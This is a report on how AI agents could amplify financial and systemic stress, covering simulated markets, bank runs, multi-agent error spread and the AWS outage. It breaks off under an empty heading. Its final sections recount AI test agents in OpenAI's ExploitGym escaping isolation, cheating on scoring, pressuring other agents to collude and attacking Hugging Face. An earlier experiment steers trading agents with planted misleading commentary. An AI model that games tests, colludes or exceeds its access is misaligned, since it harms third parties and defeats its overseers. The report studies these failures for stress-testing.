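
To test the index, Kohli generated 240 economies with random settings and ran each for five years. Kohli used the index from the first half of each run to forecast tail selling in the second half, fitting the forecasting formula on 160 economies and testing it on the other 80. In those 80, the formula explained 56% of the variation in tail selling between economies (R² = 0.56, on a logarithmic scale). The advisers' share of the market explained 23%, and the concentration of providers explained nothing.

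This is an easy test in some ways. The simulated prices follow the same square-root rule as the index, and each economy keeps its settings for all five years. Real investors change their positions, as hedge funds did in the year after the Bank of England collected its data on gilts. The test also shows only that the index can distinguish fragile economies from sturdy ones, whereas a regulator needs to know when a single economy is becoming fragile. Even in the simulations, forecasts of tail selling were off by an average of 0.39 percentage points, while the median was 0.87%.

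The index worked just as well without the feedback gain. Even when Kohli used straight-line price impact, gave every client risk rules and raised the advisers' share to 20%, the estimated gain reached only 0.06. This suggests that most of the simulated damage comes from many advisers reacting to the same volatility at once, rather than from sales causing losses that trigger more sales. But the estimate counts only reactions to the previous day's price move, so it could miss slower feedback.

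Selling could still spiral if buyers retreat. In one robustness check, a given sale could move prices up to twice as far as usual in volatile markets, and tail selling rose to 2.47%. When Kohli raised the limit to three times as far, one of the three simulated economies collapsed, while all three survived with the package of changes. Three runs are too few to estimate how likely a collapse is. But market makers withdrew in August 2007, so stress tests should include this case.

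### Replaying past crashes

Kohli also added the advisers to seven real episodes, treating the companies' actual returns as what would have happened without them. These are four of the results for advisers who manage 10% of the market:

| Episode | Actual fall in the 20 shares | Extra fall with AI advisers (percentage points) | Extra fall with the package of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, Long-Term Capital Management | 25.3% | 2.5 | 0.7 |
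| 2008, financial crisis | 67.8% | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 2020, COVID-19 | 39.7% | 8.6 | 2.5 |

In 2020, the advisers would have deepened the fall by 858 basis points, from about 40% to 48%. They did the most harm in fast crashes. In 2008 they sold early and caused sharp falls along the way, but they bought again as volatility eased, before the market reached its lowest point. The package's protection is uncertain, because the extra fall of 2.5 points in 2020 has a margin of error of 2.6 points.

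The replays cannot test whether the model predicts crashes, since no AI advisers managed 10% of the market in 2020. They may also overstate the effect, because the simulation adds the advisers' sales to real 2020 prices. Those prices already included the effect of sales by funds with volatility targets, and some clients of AI advisers might otherwise have used such funds or sold in a panic themselves. The simulation also keeps the timing of the central banks' rescue fixed, although a much deeper crash might have brought help sooner.

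Kohli acknowledges that the model covers only large American companies and leaves out bonds, the market that needed rescuing in March 2020. The model represents all investors other than the AI advisers with a formula for how prices respond to trades. Real investors might buy shares that the advisers had sold too cheaply, which would limit the fall. They might also learn to sell before the advisers do, as some institutions did when they expected portfolio insurers to sell in October 1987.

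## Language models as traders and depositors in simulated markets

Kohli had to assume how AI advisers would behave. Other researchers put a language model into the simulated market, describe the situation to it in a written prompt, and record what it does. The market's rules and the prompt's wording are still assumptions, but the researchers observe the model's reactions directly.

A language model in a simulated market can stand in for a person, in which case its behaviour has to match what people do, just as the rules in older agent-based models had to. It can also represent an AI agent, and then a difference from human behaviour is a finding rather than an error in the simulation.

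### Learning from losses

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of AI investor in a game about a mutual fund. Each investor either redeems (takes its money out now) or stays. Redeeming pays a small but certain amount. Staying can pay more, but pays less when many others redeem, because the fund has to sell assets at a cost to pay them.

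If the fund's investments are doing very well, it can survive even if everyone redeems. If they are doing very badly, it fails whatever the investors do. In between, the outcome depends on what investors expect one another to do. Suppose redeeming pays £1, while staying pays £1.20 if most others stay and 50p if most redeem. Each investor should then do what they expect most others to do, so either expectation comes true if everyone shares it.

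Some of the investors used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method often used to represent trading algorithms. They all redeemed, even when the fund was strong enough to survive a full run. The language models never redeemed in those conditions. In the middle range, some of the language models redeemed and others stayed, although the models and their instructions were identical.

Anand and colleagues attribute the Q-learning investors' behaviour to the "hot stove effect". The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. A simple Q-learning algorithm keeps an estimate of what each action is worth and updates it after each try:

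new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff − old estimate)

Here α is the learning rate. Suppose staying pays £1.50 four times out of five and nothing when the fund defaults. Staying then pays £1.20 on average, compared with £1 for redeeming. An algorithm with an α of 0.1 has correctly learned the £1.20, but then the fund defaults twice in a row. Its estimate falls to £1.08 and then to 97p, so it starts to redeem and gets no more data on how much staying usually pays.

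Q-learning algorithms typically try a random action now and then, which could correct the mistake. But if the other investors have also learned to redeem, staying earns a poor return, so trying it reinforces the mistake. Kazinnik said in an interview about the research that, in theory, uncertainty should have made no difference to these investors (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?*, 2025).

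The risk of default did not affect the language models in this way, because they did not learn from payoffs. To find out why the models disagreed, Anand and colleagues used another language model to classify each investor's written reasoning about the others. The investors had formed different expectations, and the prompt gave them no reason to prefer one expectation over another. As the fund's prospects improved, more investors expected the others to stay, and fewer redeemed.

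Giving each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund made their expectations more alike, and they then took the same action. Anand and colleagues present this as a remedy for unpredictable behaviour, but a fund manager might prefer the disagreement. If 100 investors each had a 50% chance of redeeming, and chose independently, between 40 and 60 would redeem about 95% of the time. The manager could keep enough cash to cover those redemptions, but investors who all agree might all redeem.

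Language models joined runs much more often in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), which tested a broad set of leading models. In its bank-run game, the bank failed 77% of the time on average, although nobody had told any agent to cause trouble. Letting the agents form coalitions cut this to 26%. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Anand and colleagues' models did not rush to withdraw when the fund could survive a full run, whereas too many withdrawals could bring down the bank in this game. A stress test would mostly be about banks that can fail in this way.

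### Following the crowd

Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether language models ignore their own information to follow other traders. To compare the models with financial professionals, they repeated a 2009 experiment in which the economists Cipriani and Guarino had studied professionals.

The traders deal in an asset that starts at a price of 50 and turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad news, which is right 70% of the time. Traders also see the earlier trades. Before learning their signal, they say whether they would buy, sell or not trade for each possible signal. One of them then trades, and the price adjusts.

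In one version, everyone knows there is news about the asset. The price fully reflects earlier trades, and traders do best by following their own signals. In the other, the chance of any news is only 15%. The price then reacts too little to earlier trades, because the market maker who sets it doubts that they contain information. Traders who know there is news can sometimes profit by following the crowd.

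Hansen and Lee ran both versions with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, and averaged the results:

| Share of decisions | Professionals, news certain | AI, news certain | Professionals, news uncertain | AI, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed both signals | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Followed one signal, did not trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
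| Ignored the signal and followed the crowd | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Ignored the signal and traded against the crowd | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| Other, mainly not trading at all | 21% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The AI agents never followed the crowd, but the professionals rarely did either. The models also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. When news was certain, Llama followed both signals 98% of the time, while Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro did so less than 40% of the time, less often than the professionals did.

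When news was uncertain, the AI agents could have earned more in about 37% of cases by following the crowd instead of both signals, but they missed every opportunity. In one case, other traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 ignored what those trades revealed. It reasoned that the asset was worth 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one, so it would buy on white and sell on blue.

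Each buy suggests a white signal, which multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. A sell divides them by the same number. Four buys and one sell therefore leave odds of (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1. A blue signal cuts this to 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84%. The asset is then worth about 84 on average, so the trader should buy even after a blue signal. Hansen and Lee's exact figure is 83 because they allow for a few trades that contain no information.

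With a prompt that guided the agents to maximise profit, 47% of their decisions followed the crowd. The average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15.0 in the experiment's currency, but the worst loss grew from 11 to 28. A trading firm would have an obvious reason to use a prompt like this, so the low level of herding found with plain instructions may not hold for the agents that firms deploy.

Herding for profit moves the price towards the asset's value when earlier traders were well informed, but it also makes trades more alike when those traders were wrong. In an older type of experiment known for producing bubbles among human traders, language models usually kept prices close to the asset's value, according to *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025). The models' final wealth varied less than people's, which suggests that their strategies were more alike.

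### Depositors at a simulated Silicon Valley Bank

In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini to stand in for every human depositor in their simulation. In each round, a depositor sees the bank's cash, other assets and estimated risk of default, the share of depositors who withdrew in the last round, and posts from its contacts. It then withdraws its money or leaves it in the bank, and can write a post.

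Rajan and Ruaño first compared GPT-4.1-mini with people in a laboratory experiment. Participants had chosen between a fragile bank with a high return and a safer bank with a lower one, and then decided whether to withdraw early. Like people, the model chose the safer bank more often as the banks became more vulnerable, and its early withdrawals rose mainly when vulnerability was high. But its choices varied less than people's, and adding examples to the prompt made the match worse. The comparison covered only first-round choices in one experiment, so it does not show whether the model would withdraw as people do after several rounds of bad news.

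They then simulated SVB, First Republic (another Californian bank that failed in 2023), and a regional bank that survived. Each bank had 50 depositors, and the main run lasted 50 rounds of about four hours each.

| | SVB | First Republic | Regional bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured deposits | 93% | 68% | 40% |
| Starting risk of default | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| Withdrawals that lead regulators to close the bank | 25% | 35% | 40% |
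| Withdrawals in the main run | 30% | 40% | 6% |
| Result | Failed | Failed | Survived |

The banks failed in the right order, but largely because of the simulation's design. Rajan and Ruaño scripted a rise in SVB's risk to match events and gave the regional bank the strongest starting position. They also modeled the regional bank on a real one chosen partly because online discussion of SVB had barely spread to it. Its survival is therefore weak evidence that the simulation can be used to identify safe banks.

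The prompt matters even more, because it tells depositors that they are more likely to withdraw if the risk of default is high, if their contacts are worried, or if many people withdrew in the last round. It also warns uninsured depositors that they could lose most or all of their money. In the main run, the withdrawal rate was 81% for uninsured depositors and 35% for insured ones. It is realistic that uninsured depositors withdrew more, but a model that simply followed the prompt would produce the same pattern. The tester has moved the behavioural rule from the code into the prompt, so the rule is still partly an assumption.

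Rajan and Ruaño also replaced the language model with a formula that combined the bank's condition, other depositors' posts and recent withdrawals. The banks failed in the same order, and the tipping point still came when roughly 10% of the distress at SVB spilled over to First Republic's depositors. Reassuringly, the tipping point does not depend on one model's quirks, but this also suggests that using a language model added little to the main result.

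First Republic failed more often when the links between banks were combined. It failed in 4 of 20 simulations with only shared depositors, and in 1 of 20 with only the communication network. It failed in 13 with both, and in 17 when the spillover of information was added. A stress test that examined each link separately would have greatly underestimated the bank's risk of failure in the simulation.

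The numbers are less reliable. Depositors withdrew an average of 36% of SVB's deposits over 20 simulations, compared with about 24% in reality before regulators closed the bank. But the real figure leaves out the much larger withdrawals that managers expected the next day, and the simulation caps withdrawals at 10% of deposits per round. Rajan and Ruaño also report that a standard theory of bank runs predicts withdrawals of over 99%, which makes the simulation look closer to reality. However, their own formula implies almost no withdrawals, because it has depositors withdraw when a measure of the bank's strength appears to be below 0.25, and they put SVB's at 0.93.

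### When every trader reads the same news

Kohli took a value for the agreement between providers from an experiment by Ross and colleagues, which also tested whether better models behave more alike. After controlling for the gap between price and fair value, trades among the seven models were more correlated for pairs of more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. If this holds more widely, a firm that switches to another provider's best model may gain little diversity.

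The evidence is weaker than the statistics imply because each model appeared in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could affect many results. In a separate survey of earlier research, Wang and Saxena cite a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. This supports the idea that models act alike, but not that more capable models act more alike.

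Similar behaviour among traders can keep a market's prices accurate. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which an asset's fair value starts at $100, jumps to $120 and later drops to $90. They filled it with random traders and gradually replaced these with copies of a single language model. The more copies there were, the closer the price stayed to fair value. With no random traders left, the average gap was $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini's gap was the smallest because it traded most aggressively when the price differed from fair value.

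The benefit disappeared when every agent read the same misleading commentary. Eight comments in each round said that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. If the displayed value is $120 and the price is $100, an agent should buy, but one that believes the comments values the asset at about $92–96 and sells. With harmless commentary, every trade by all three models moved the price in the right direction. With the misleading commentary, the share of trades that did so fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

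The agents reasonably took the comments seriously, since an investor who learns that a valuation is wrong should use a better one. The comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so part of the effect may be obedience. Real news is usually less unanimous, so the experiment is best seen as a severe scenario.

### Why the results on herding differ

Hansen and Lee tested whether agents copy other traders, while Ross and colleagues mostly tested whether agents react similarly to shared information. Agents can show a lot of one behavior and little of the other.

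Suppose 100 agents trade only on the information they receive and ignore one another. If each gets a separate signal that is right 70% of the time, and the news is good, about 70 will buy and 30 will sell. If all 100 get the same signal, they will all buy or all sell. They ignore one another in both cases, but in the second they look like a herd. Relying on the information supplied made agents safe in Hansen and Lee's experiment, but the same tendency could have made them dangerous in Ross and colleagues'.

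| Experiment | AI models | Information | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | Q-learning; a language model the bulletin does not name | The same for all, or private signals | Q-learning investors run too much; language models disagree |
| Hansen and Lee | Four language models | Different private signals | Little copying unless the prompt encourages it |
| Rajan and Ruaño | gpt-4.1-mini | Bank data and contacts' posts | Runs spread when several links combine |
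| Ross and colleagues | Seven language models, three of them in the market simulation | The same for all | Helpful when the information is true, harmful when it is false |

The payoffs also differ. A depositor in a bank run has a reason to leave because others are leaving, whereas in Hansen and Lee's market, other people's trades matter only for what they reveal about the asset. An agent that never copies trades could still join a run, so a regulator would need to test both situations, using the information that real agents would receive.

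This is part of the purpose of Project Logos, a simulation by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project will compare asset managers that follow fixed rules with ones based on language models, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. A poster for the project also lists tests under stress and ways to change the agents' behaviour. The partners plan to produce a working simulation and a report. The project was still under way in June 2026, and the partners have not announced any results.

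Including fixed-rule managers is a good choice, given what happened in the bank-run simulation. If both kinds of manager sell together in the same scenario, the cause is probably the market or their shared constraints. If only the language models sell together, the cause is more likely to be the models or their prompts.

### From one payment agent to a payment system

Researchers have also tested a language model as a cash manager at a bank. Large payments between banks usually go through a real-time gross settlement system, run by a central bank, which settles each payment individually and immediately. A bank needs enough money in its account for every payment, even if it expects to receive the same amount an hour later. Paying early uses up cash or requires borrowing, while paying late delays other banks.

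*From prompts to payments*, a policy brief from the European finance research network SUERF, reports that in prompt-based tests a language model without special training kept a cash reserve, put urgent payments first when money was short, and adjusted to new information. The brief still recommends human oversight and protection against cyberattacks and supplier failures.

These tests cover one component, but a payment system can fail even if every component passes. Suppose bank A owes B, B owes C, and C owes A £10 million each. Each bank has £12 million and wants to keep at least £5 million in reserve. Each bank's agent prudently waits to be paid first, so nobody pays. If any one of them had paid, the other two would have paid in turn, and all three banks would have ended the day with £12 million.

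Component tests can still provide inputs for a model of the whole system. If each agent waits 40% of the time when tested alone in this situation, and their choices are independent, the chance that all three wait is 0.4³, or 6.4%. If all three banks use the same language model and it always makes the same choice for each of them, the chance is 40%. The tester therefore needs to measure how often the agents wait together as well as how often each one waits. A full model would also have to cover how behavior changes over time, since an agent that has waited for an hour may behave differently from one that has just started waiting.

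### Prompts, versions and mixtures

A common objection to all these experiments is that a small change in the prompt could change the result. Hansen and Lee's work supports this objection. They replaced the white and blue signals with green and red ones. When green meant good news and red meant bad news, the agents followed both signals 99% of the time. When they swapped the colours, which left the economics of the experiment unchanged, the agents followed both signals 51% of the time, and in 25% of cases they bought on bad news and sold on good news.

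In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), AI agents traded books on behalf of the company's employees. Anthropic then repeated the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model had a larger effect than the instructions on how well an agent negotiated. Hansen and Lee's profit-seeking prompt still had a large effect, because some instructions change an agent's strategy much more than others, so a tester would need to vary both the model and the instructions.

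Hansen and Lee used models from early 2025 or before, and warn that later ones may behave differently. If more capable models act more alike, as Ross and colleagues found, results from older, less capable models could make a market look safer than it is.

Few of the experiments mix different kinds of agent. Ross and colleagues put only one language model at a time into their market, and Rajan and Ruaño used a single model for every depositor. In a mixed market, one group's actions could trigger a reaction in another. Suppose a fund has 30 Q-learning investors and 70 language models, and it can survive if fewer than 40 redeem. The Q-learning investors all redeem after a few bad experiences. If just 10 of the language models follow, the fund fails, even though tests of the language models alone might have found no run. Kazinnik told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab that one direction for future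 research was to study such mixtures, including agents that act more like people.

A tester can answer much of this objection by running more versions, which costs far less than bringing in human traders. A result that holds across twenty prompts and five models is more trustworthy than one from a single setup. But a regulator would learn most by using the prompts that firms use, and firms may regard those as trade secrets.

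### Behaviour in a test and with real money

A more difficult objection is that an AI agent may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Many of these experiments come from well-known economics papers that are probably in the models' training data. Anand and colleagues say that the language models they tested used economic theory in their reasoning. A model that recognises a textbook bank run may give the textbook answer but act differently when a customer's savings are at stake and the news is unclear.

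None of the four experiments rules this out. The clearest check would be to give an agent the same decision twice, once in a simulation and once with real money, but a real bank run is hard to arrange. The nearest evidence is in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), which reports on two groups of AI agents trading cryptocurrencies. One group had 3,505 user-funded accounts and traded for 21 days in February and March 2026. The other had around 100 agents active at a time between June and August.

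These agents did not trade like the near-rational ones in the laboratory. In 43% of positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within a day, but almost half of those ended in a loss. Automatic orders to close a position at a set gain or loss would have improved results by an average of 0.39% per position.

This is a good reason not to assume that an agent that does well in a laboratory will do well in a market. It does not show that the agents behave better when they recognise a test, because real cryptocurrency markets are much noisier than a game with one asset and a signal of known accuracy, and the agents there were following their users' instructions.

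Barton and colleagues also saved 416 situations that the agents had met in real trading and gave them to several leading models. The quality of the models' decisions did not differ measurably, but some model families changed their choices much more than others when they faced the same situation again. Using saved situations in this way could also be a better method for stress testing. They look like the agent's ordinary work, so it has fewer clues that it is being tested, and the tester can compare its choices with the original agent's. The method works less well for a crisis, because nobody has yet recorded these agents in a severe one.

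### Measuring what nobody can interpret

In traditional economics, one trader may know facts that another does not, but both can describe the world in the same terms. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), Markus Brunnermeier, who helped develop the theory of margin spirals, argues that AI agents may break this assumption. They can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to translate an agent's decision rule into concepts they understand. He calls this "asymmetric understanding".

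If Brunnermeier is right, prices become harder to interpret, because nobody knows what to infer about an asset from an agent's purchase of it. Central banks also lose an advantage, since agents may predict the banks' actions better than the banks can predict theirs. Brunnermeier regards circuit breakers, which halt trading after sharp price moves, and kill switches as partly an illusion. He wants stress tests to include a scenario about the structure of AI markets. He presents all this as preparation for an extreme case and thinks AI's benefits will probably outweigh its risks.

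The argument is a problem for studies that rely on agents' explanations. Anand and colleagues inferred their investors' expectations from written reasoning, which may not have produced the decisions. The stated expectations changed with the fund's prospects, as theory predicts, but a model that had learned the theory could write such explanations whatever the real cause of its choice.

A stress test can measure behaviour without interpreting it. The Bank of England needed to know that a pension scheme took a week to send money, but not why. Likewise, if an agent never sells in 300 independent tests of a 10% price fall, the tester can be 95% confident that it would sell less than 1% of the time in those conditions.

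Such tests show only how agents behave in the conditions tested. A tester who had used only green for good news would have concluded that Hansen and Lee's agents almost always followed their signals. A tester who had used only harmless commentary would have found that Ross and colleagues' agents always traded in the right direction. Repeating the same test would have made both testers more confident without revealing the failure. People also surprise regulators in new conditions, but regulators can often guess which changes will matter to a person, while few would have thought of swapping red and green to test an agent.

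Testers can reduce this risk by searching for conditions in which behaviour changes abruptly, including odd ones that should make no difference. They cannot search every condition, and an agent that learns from the central bank's responses may create new ones. Brunnermeier's proposals for markets are most useful against the reactions that tests miss. He suggests separating parts of the financial system and keeping a version that people can run themselves. This would limit the damage, though separate markets would have fewer buyers and sellers in normal times.

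## Cascades among AI agents outside finance

AI agents that write software, answer customers or do research affect one another through messages, shared files and memory, and computing services that can handle only a limited number of requests. No price connects them as it does traders in a market, where one trader's sale lowers the price for everyone who holds the same asset.

This makes their cascades harder to model than fire sales. Everyone in a market can see the price, and a tester can estimate how far £1 million of sales will move it. A message reaches only some agents, and its effect depends on its content. Errors are also less likely to cancel out. In Kohli's simulation, some advisers' purchases offset other advisers' sales. But if one agent overestimates how much memory a program needs and another underestimates how long it takes to run, neither error offsets the other.

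Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, identify six ways in which a team of agents can fail, even when one organisation controls all of them:

- Agents pass on and reinforce one another's errors.
- They misread messages, lose information or talk in circles.
- Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Agents go along with one another's mistakes instead of checking them.
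- They make wrong assumptions about what other agents know or will do.
- Each agent pursues its own goal sensibly, but the overall result is bad.

How far any of these failures spreads depends partly on who passes work to whom.

### Chains, hubs and checkers

Suppose one agent in a team of six starts with a false figure. Any other agent that receives the figure has a 50% chance of noticing the error and stopping it. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next, and the last one writes the result. In a hub, a coordinator exchanges work with the other five agents and writes the result. In a third arrangement, five agents work separately, and a checker writes the result from their answers.

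| Arrangement | Where the false figure starts | Average number of agents that use it | Chance that the final result is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | First agent | 2.0 | 3% |
| Hub | Coordinator | 3.5 | 100% |
| Hub | One of the other five | 2.5 | 50% |
| Separate agents and a checker | One of the five | 1.5 | 50% |

The chain protects the final result best because five agents in turn can stop the wrong figure. But this works only if they notice the error independently. If all six agents use the same model, and either all of them would notice the error or none would, the chain's result is also wrong half the time.

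The checker can do better than 50% if all five agents do the same task, since one false figure would stand out against four correct ones. But comparing answers doesn't help if the false figure was in the material all five received.

To see how different systems cope with bad material, de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez (2026), in *When Stress Becomes Signal*, gave five of them the same reports on banks' finances. There were 50 clean reports and 500 distorted ones, which contained contradictory claims, out-of-date figures, ambiguous references and unnecessary detail. The systems only wrote risk analyses and did not trade. An automatic judge scored the quality of each analysis from 0 to 1:

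| Arrangement | Clean reports | Distorted reports | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.83 | 0.57 | 31.8% |
| A debate, with a controller that can ask for a stricter answer | 0.82 | 0.55 | 32.6% |
| Four specialists whose work is combined | 0.81 | 0.55 | 32.8% |
| An optimist, a pessimist and an arbitrator | 0.83 | 0.55 | 33.7% |
| Three independent analysts and a consensus builder | 0.84 | 0.54 | 35.4% |

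The three independent analysts did best with clean reports and worst with distorted ones. The differences between arrangements were small, but no team did better than a single agent once the reports were distorted. We would expect this from a common exposure, because adding analysts adds no reliable information.

The judge was given only the report and the analysis, and it marked down answers that ignored contradictions or stale data. The scores therefore measure how carefully a system handled the flaws, which may differ from how often its conclusions were wrong.

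The experiment also distorted the material for the whole team, so it cannot show how an error spreads from one member to the others. To measure that, a tester could give one agent an unusual false number, such as 41,873, and count how many of the others use it. Repeating this in each arrangement would give the acceptance rates that determine whether a fault passes the spread threshold in the Federal Reserve model.

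### Retries and overload

Agents that use the same service can also harm one another without exchanging any information. They can make an overload worse by retrying failed calls, as in the earlier example of five companies' agents.

Suppose each failed call causes three retries, and each extra call causes an average of 0.4 more failures. The feedback gain is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so failures multiply. If agents may retry only twice, the gain is 0.8 and the failures die out. Starting with 100 failed calls, the number of new failures in each round is:

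| Retries after each failure | Gain | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1.2 | 120 | 144 | 173 | 207 | 249 |
| Two | 0.8 | 80 | 64 | 51 | 41 | 33 |

Retrying failed requests is the most like a margin spiral of all the ways agents affect one another, because agents demand more from a service when it has the least spare capacity. Each agent acts sensibly, since retrying usually works when a fault is brief.

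The figure of 0.4 depends on how busy the service is. If the service has plenty of spare capacity, an extra call causes no failures. If it is full, each extra call that gets through displaces another one, so the figure rises to about 1, and the gain is 2 even with a limit of two retries. A limit that works on a normal day may fail in a crisis, and a tester who measures the gain on a normal day will underestimate how high it can get. Longer waits between attempts help because they give the service time to recover.

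Retries can also multiply when agents rely on one another. Suppose an agent asks a second agent for help, the second agent uses a software tool, and the tool calls a database. If each of the three makes up to four attempts, one request can turn into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 database calls. The company running each one might consider three retries reasonable without knowing what the others had chosen.

A tester can read an ordinary program's retry limit in its code. When a service fails, an agent built on a language model may instead decide whether to try again, ask another agent or switch to a different service. The tester would have to measure these choices during a failure.

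### Amazon's outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025, an overload of this kind hit Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. The programs that caused it followed fixed rules, but many AI agents depend on similar services.

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use, lost its internet address in northern Virginia shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October. Two automatic programs that update such addresses had interfered with each other. Engineers restored the address by 2:25 a.m.

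The overload started after that repair. A separate AWS system manages the physical servers that run customers' programs. It holds a temporary lease on each server and must renew it through regular checks that depend on DynamoDB. Many leases expired while the database was unreachable, and AWS could not start new customer programs on those servers.

When the database came back, the system tried to renew the leases across its whole fleet. There were so many that the renewals timed out before they could finish, so the system put them back in the queue and tried again. It made no progress, a state AWS describes as "congestive collapse".

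The engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart some of the machines, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 a.m. the system had a lease on every server, three hours after the original fault ended. AWS gives no count of the repeated attempts, so we can't calculate the gain. But a system that makes no progress must be creating new work at least as fast as it finishes old work, which suggests a gain of about one or more.

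Another loop developed later that morning. AWS started using some new servers before their network connections were ready, so automatic health checks sometimes failed even though the equipment was sound. Equipment dropped out of service after a failed check and returned after the next successful one. This switching overloaded the health-check system, which slowed down and caused even more capacity to be removed. Engineers broke the loop at 9:36 a.m. by turning off some of the automatic removals. The removal rule was meant to protect each part of the system but had weakened the whole, as a strict leverage limit can during a fire sale.

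The disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours after engineers fixed the database's address. A stress test that ended with that repair would have missed most of the disruption. AWS already tested its systems at large scale, but afterwards it decided to add tests of how the server-management system recovers. It also planned to limit incoming work based on the length of the queue and to cap how much capacity the health checks can remove. The cap resembles the limit on AI advisers' trading in Kohli's simulation.

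A smaller failure involved a link that would have been easy to overlook. AWS's customer support site could bypass a system that holds account information, but only if that system didn't respond. During the outage the system returned invalid answers instead, so the site didn't bypass it and locked out legitimate customers.

The other failure affected Redshift, a data analysis service. Some customers worldwide could not run queries for about an hour and a half, because a defect had made one login method depend on northern Virginia. A map of the intended connections would have shown the other regions as independent.

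### Agents that found one another

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, on tens of thousands of AI agents. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents isolated from one another, but many began to communicate, and some went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how this behaviour spread. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI gave the three researchers the agents' messages and about 1,300 detailed records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

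The agents could all install software from the same internal store. The store did not isolate its users from one another, so an agent could leave a short message there for others to read. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help there.

| Time | Use of the message board |
|---|---|
| After 3 hours | 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages |
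| After 6 hours | 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages |
| By the end of 13 July | About 1,200 agents had taken part, with over 70,000 messages and files |

About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The number of agents on the board rose quickly at first and then more slowly, unlike in a simple model of contagion. In the first three hours 53 agents posted, and in the next three only 23 new ones did. Many more joined when OpenAI launched further groups of agents on 10 and 11 July. A model with a fixed population would not have predicted this later growth, because it would have left out the new agents, which had not yet seen the board.

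Stopping the agent that started the main board would probably not have prevented the agents from communicating. Other agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier, and the main board's founder did not know about it.

The agents had a common reason to look for help. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were more likely to take part if OpenAI let them work for longer. Nearly all of them ran on the same internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. In the terms of a stress test, the impossible tasks were the shock, and the shared model made the agents likely to react to it in similar ways.

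### From one discovery to hundreds of agents

On 11 July, one agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face. The share of agents on the board that had taken part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. These figures cover only agents already using the board, a small minority of the tens of thousands in the test, so they are not typical of OpenAI's agents.

To find out why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that did so around the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

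| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about how the test was scored, or access to the scoring system | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they saw a new way to reach a goal they already had, and a minority were following orders. The herding experiments distinguished between agents that copy one another and agents that react alike to the same information. Here the two overlapped, because the information the agents reacted to came from other agents.

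The network also developed a hub that nobody had designed. One agent with an unusually large budget became a coordinator and gave out about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work from it, directly or through other agents. It mostly coordinated efforts to cheat in the test, while other agents led the attack.

Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not determine. All the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by then, and activity on the board fell sharply. We can't tell whether losing the coordinators ended the cascade, because so many ordinary agents stopped too.

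Financial models would also have missed that some of these agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the rest, because the banks and traders in those models look after themselves. The coordinator had recruiters look for agents that were close to running out of budget, and the recruiters sometimes pressured these agents to volunteer. One agent reasoned that it should "obey collective". OpenAI believes the habit of collaborating through improvised channels came from training in which the models had an official tool for working together.

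### False beliefs on the message board

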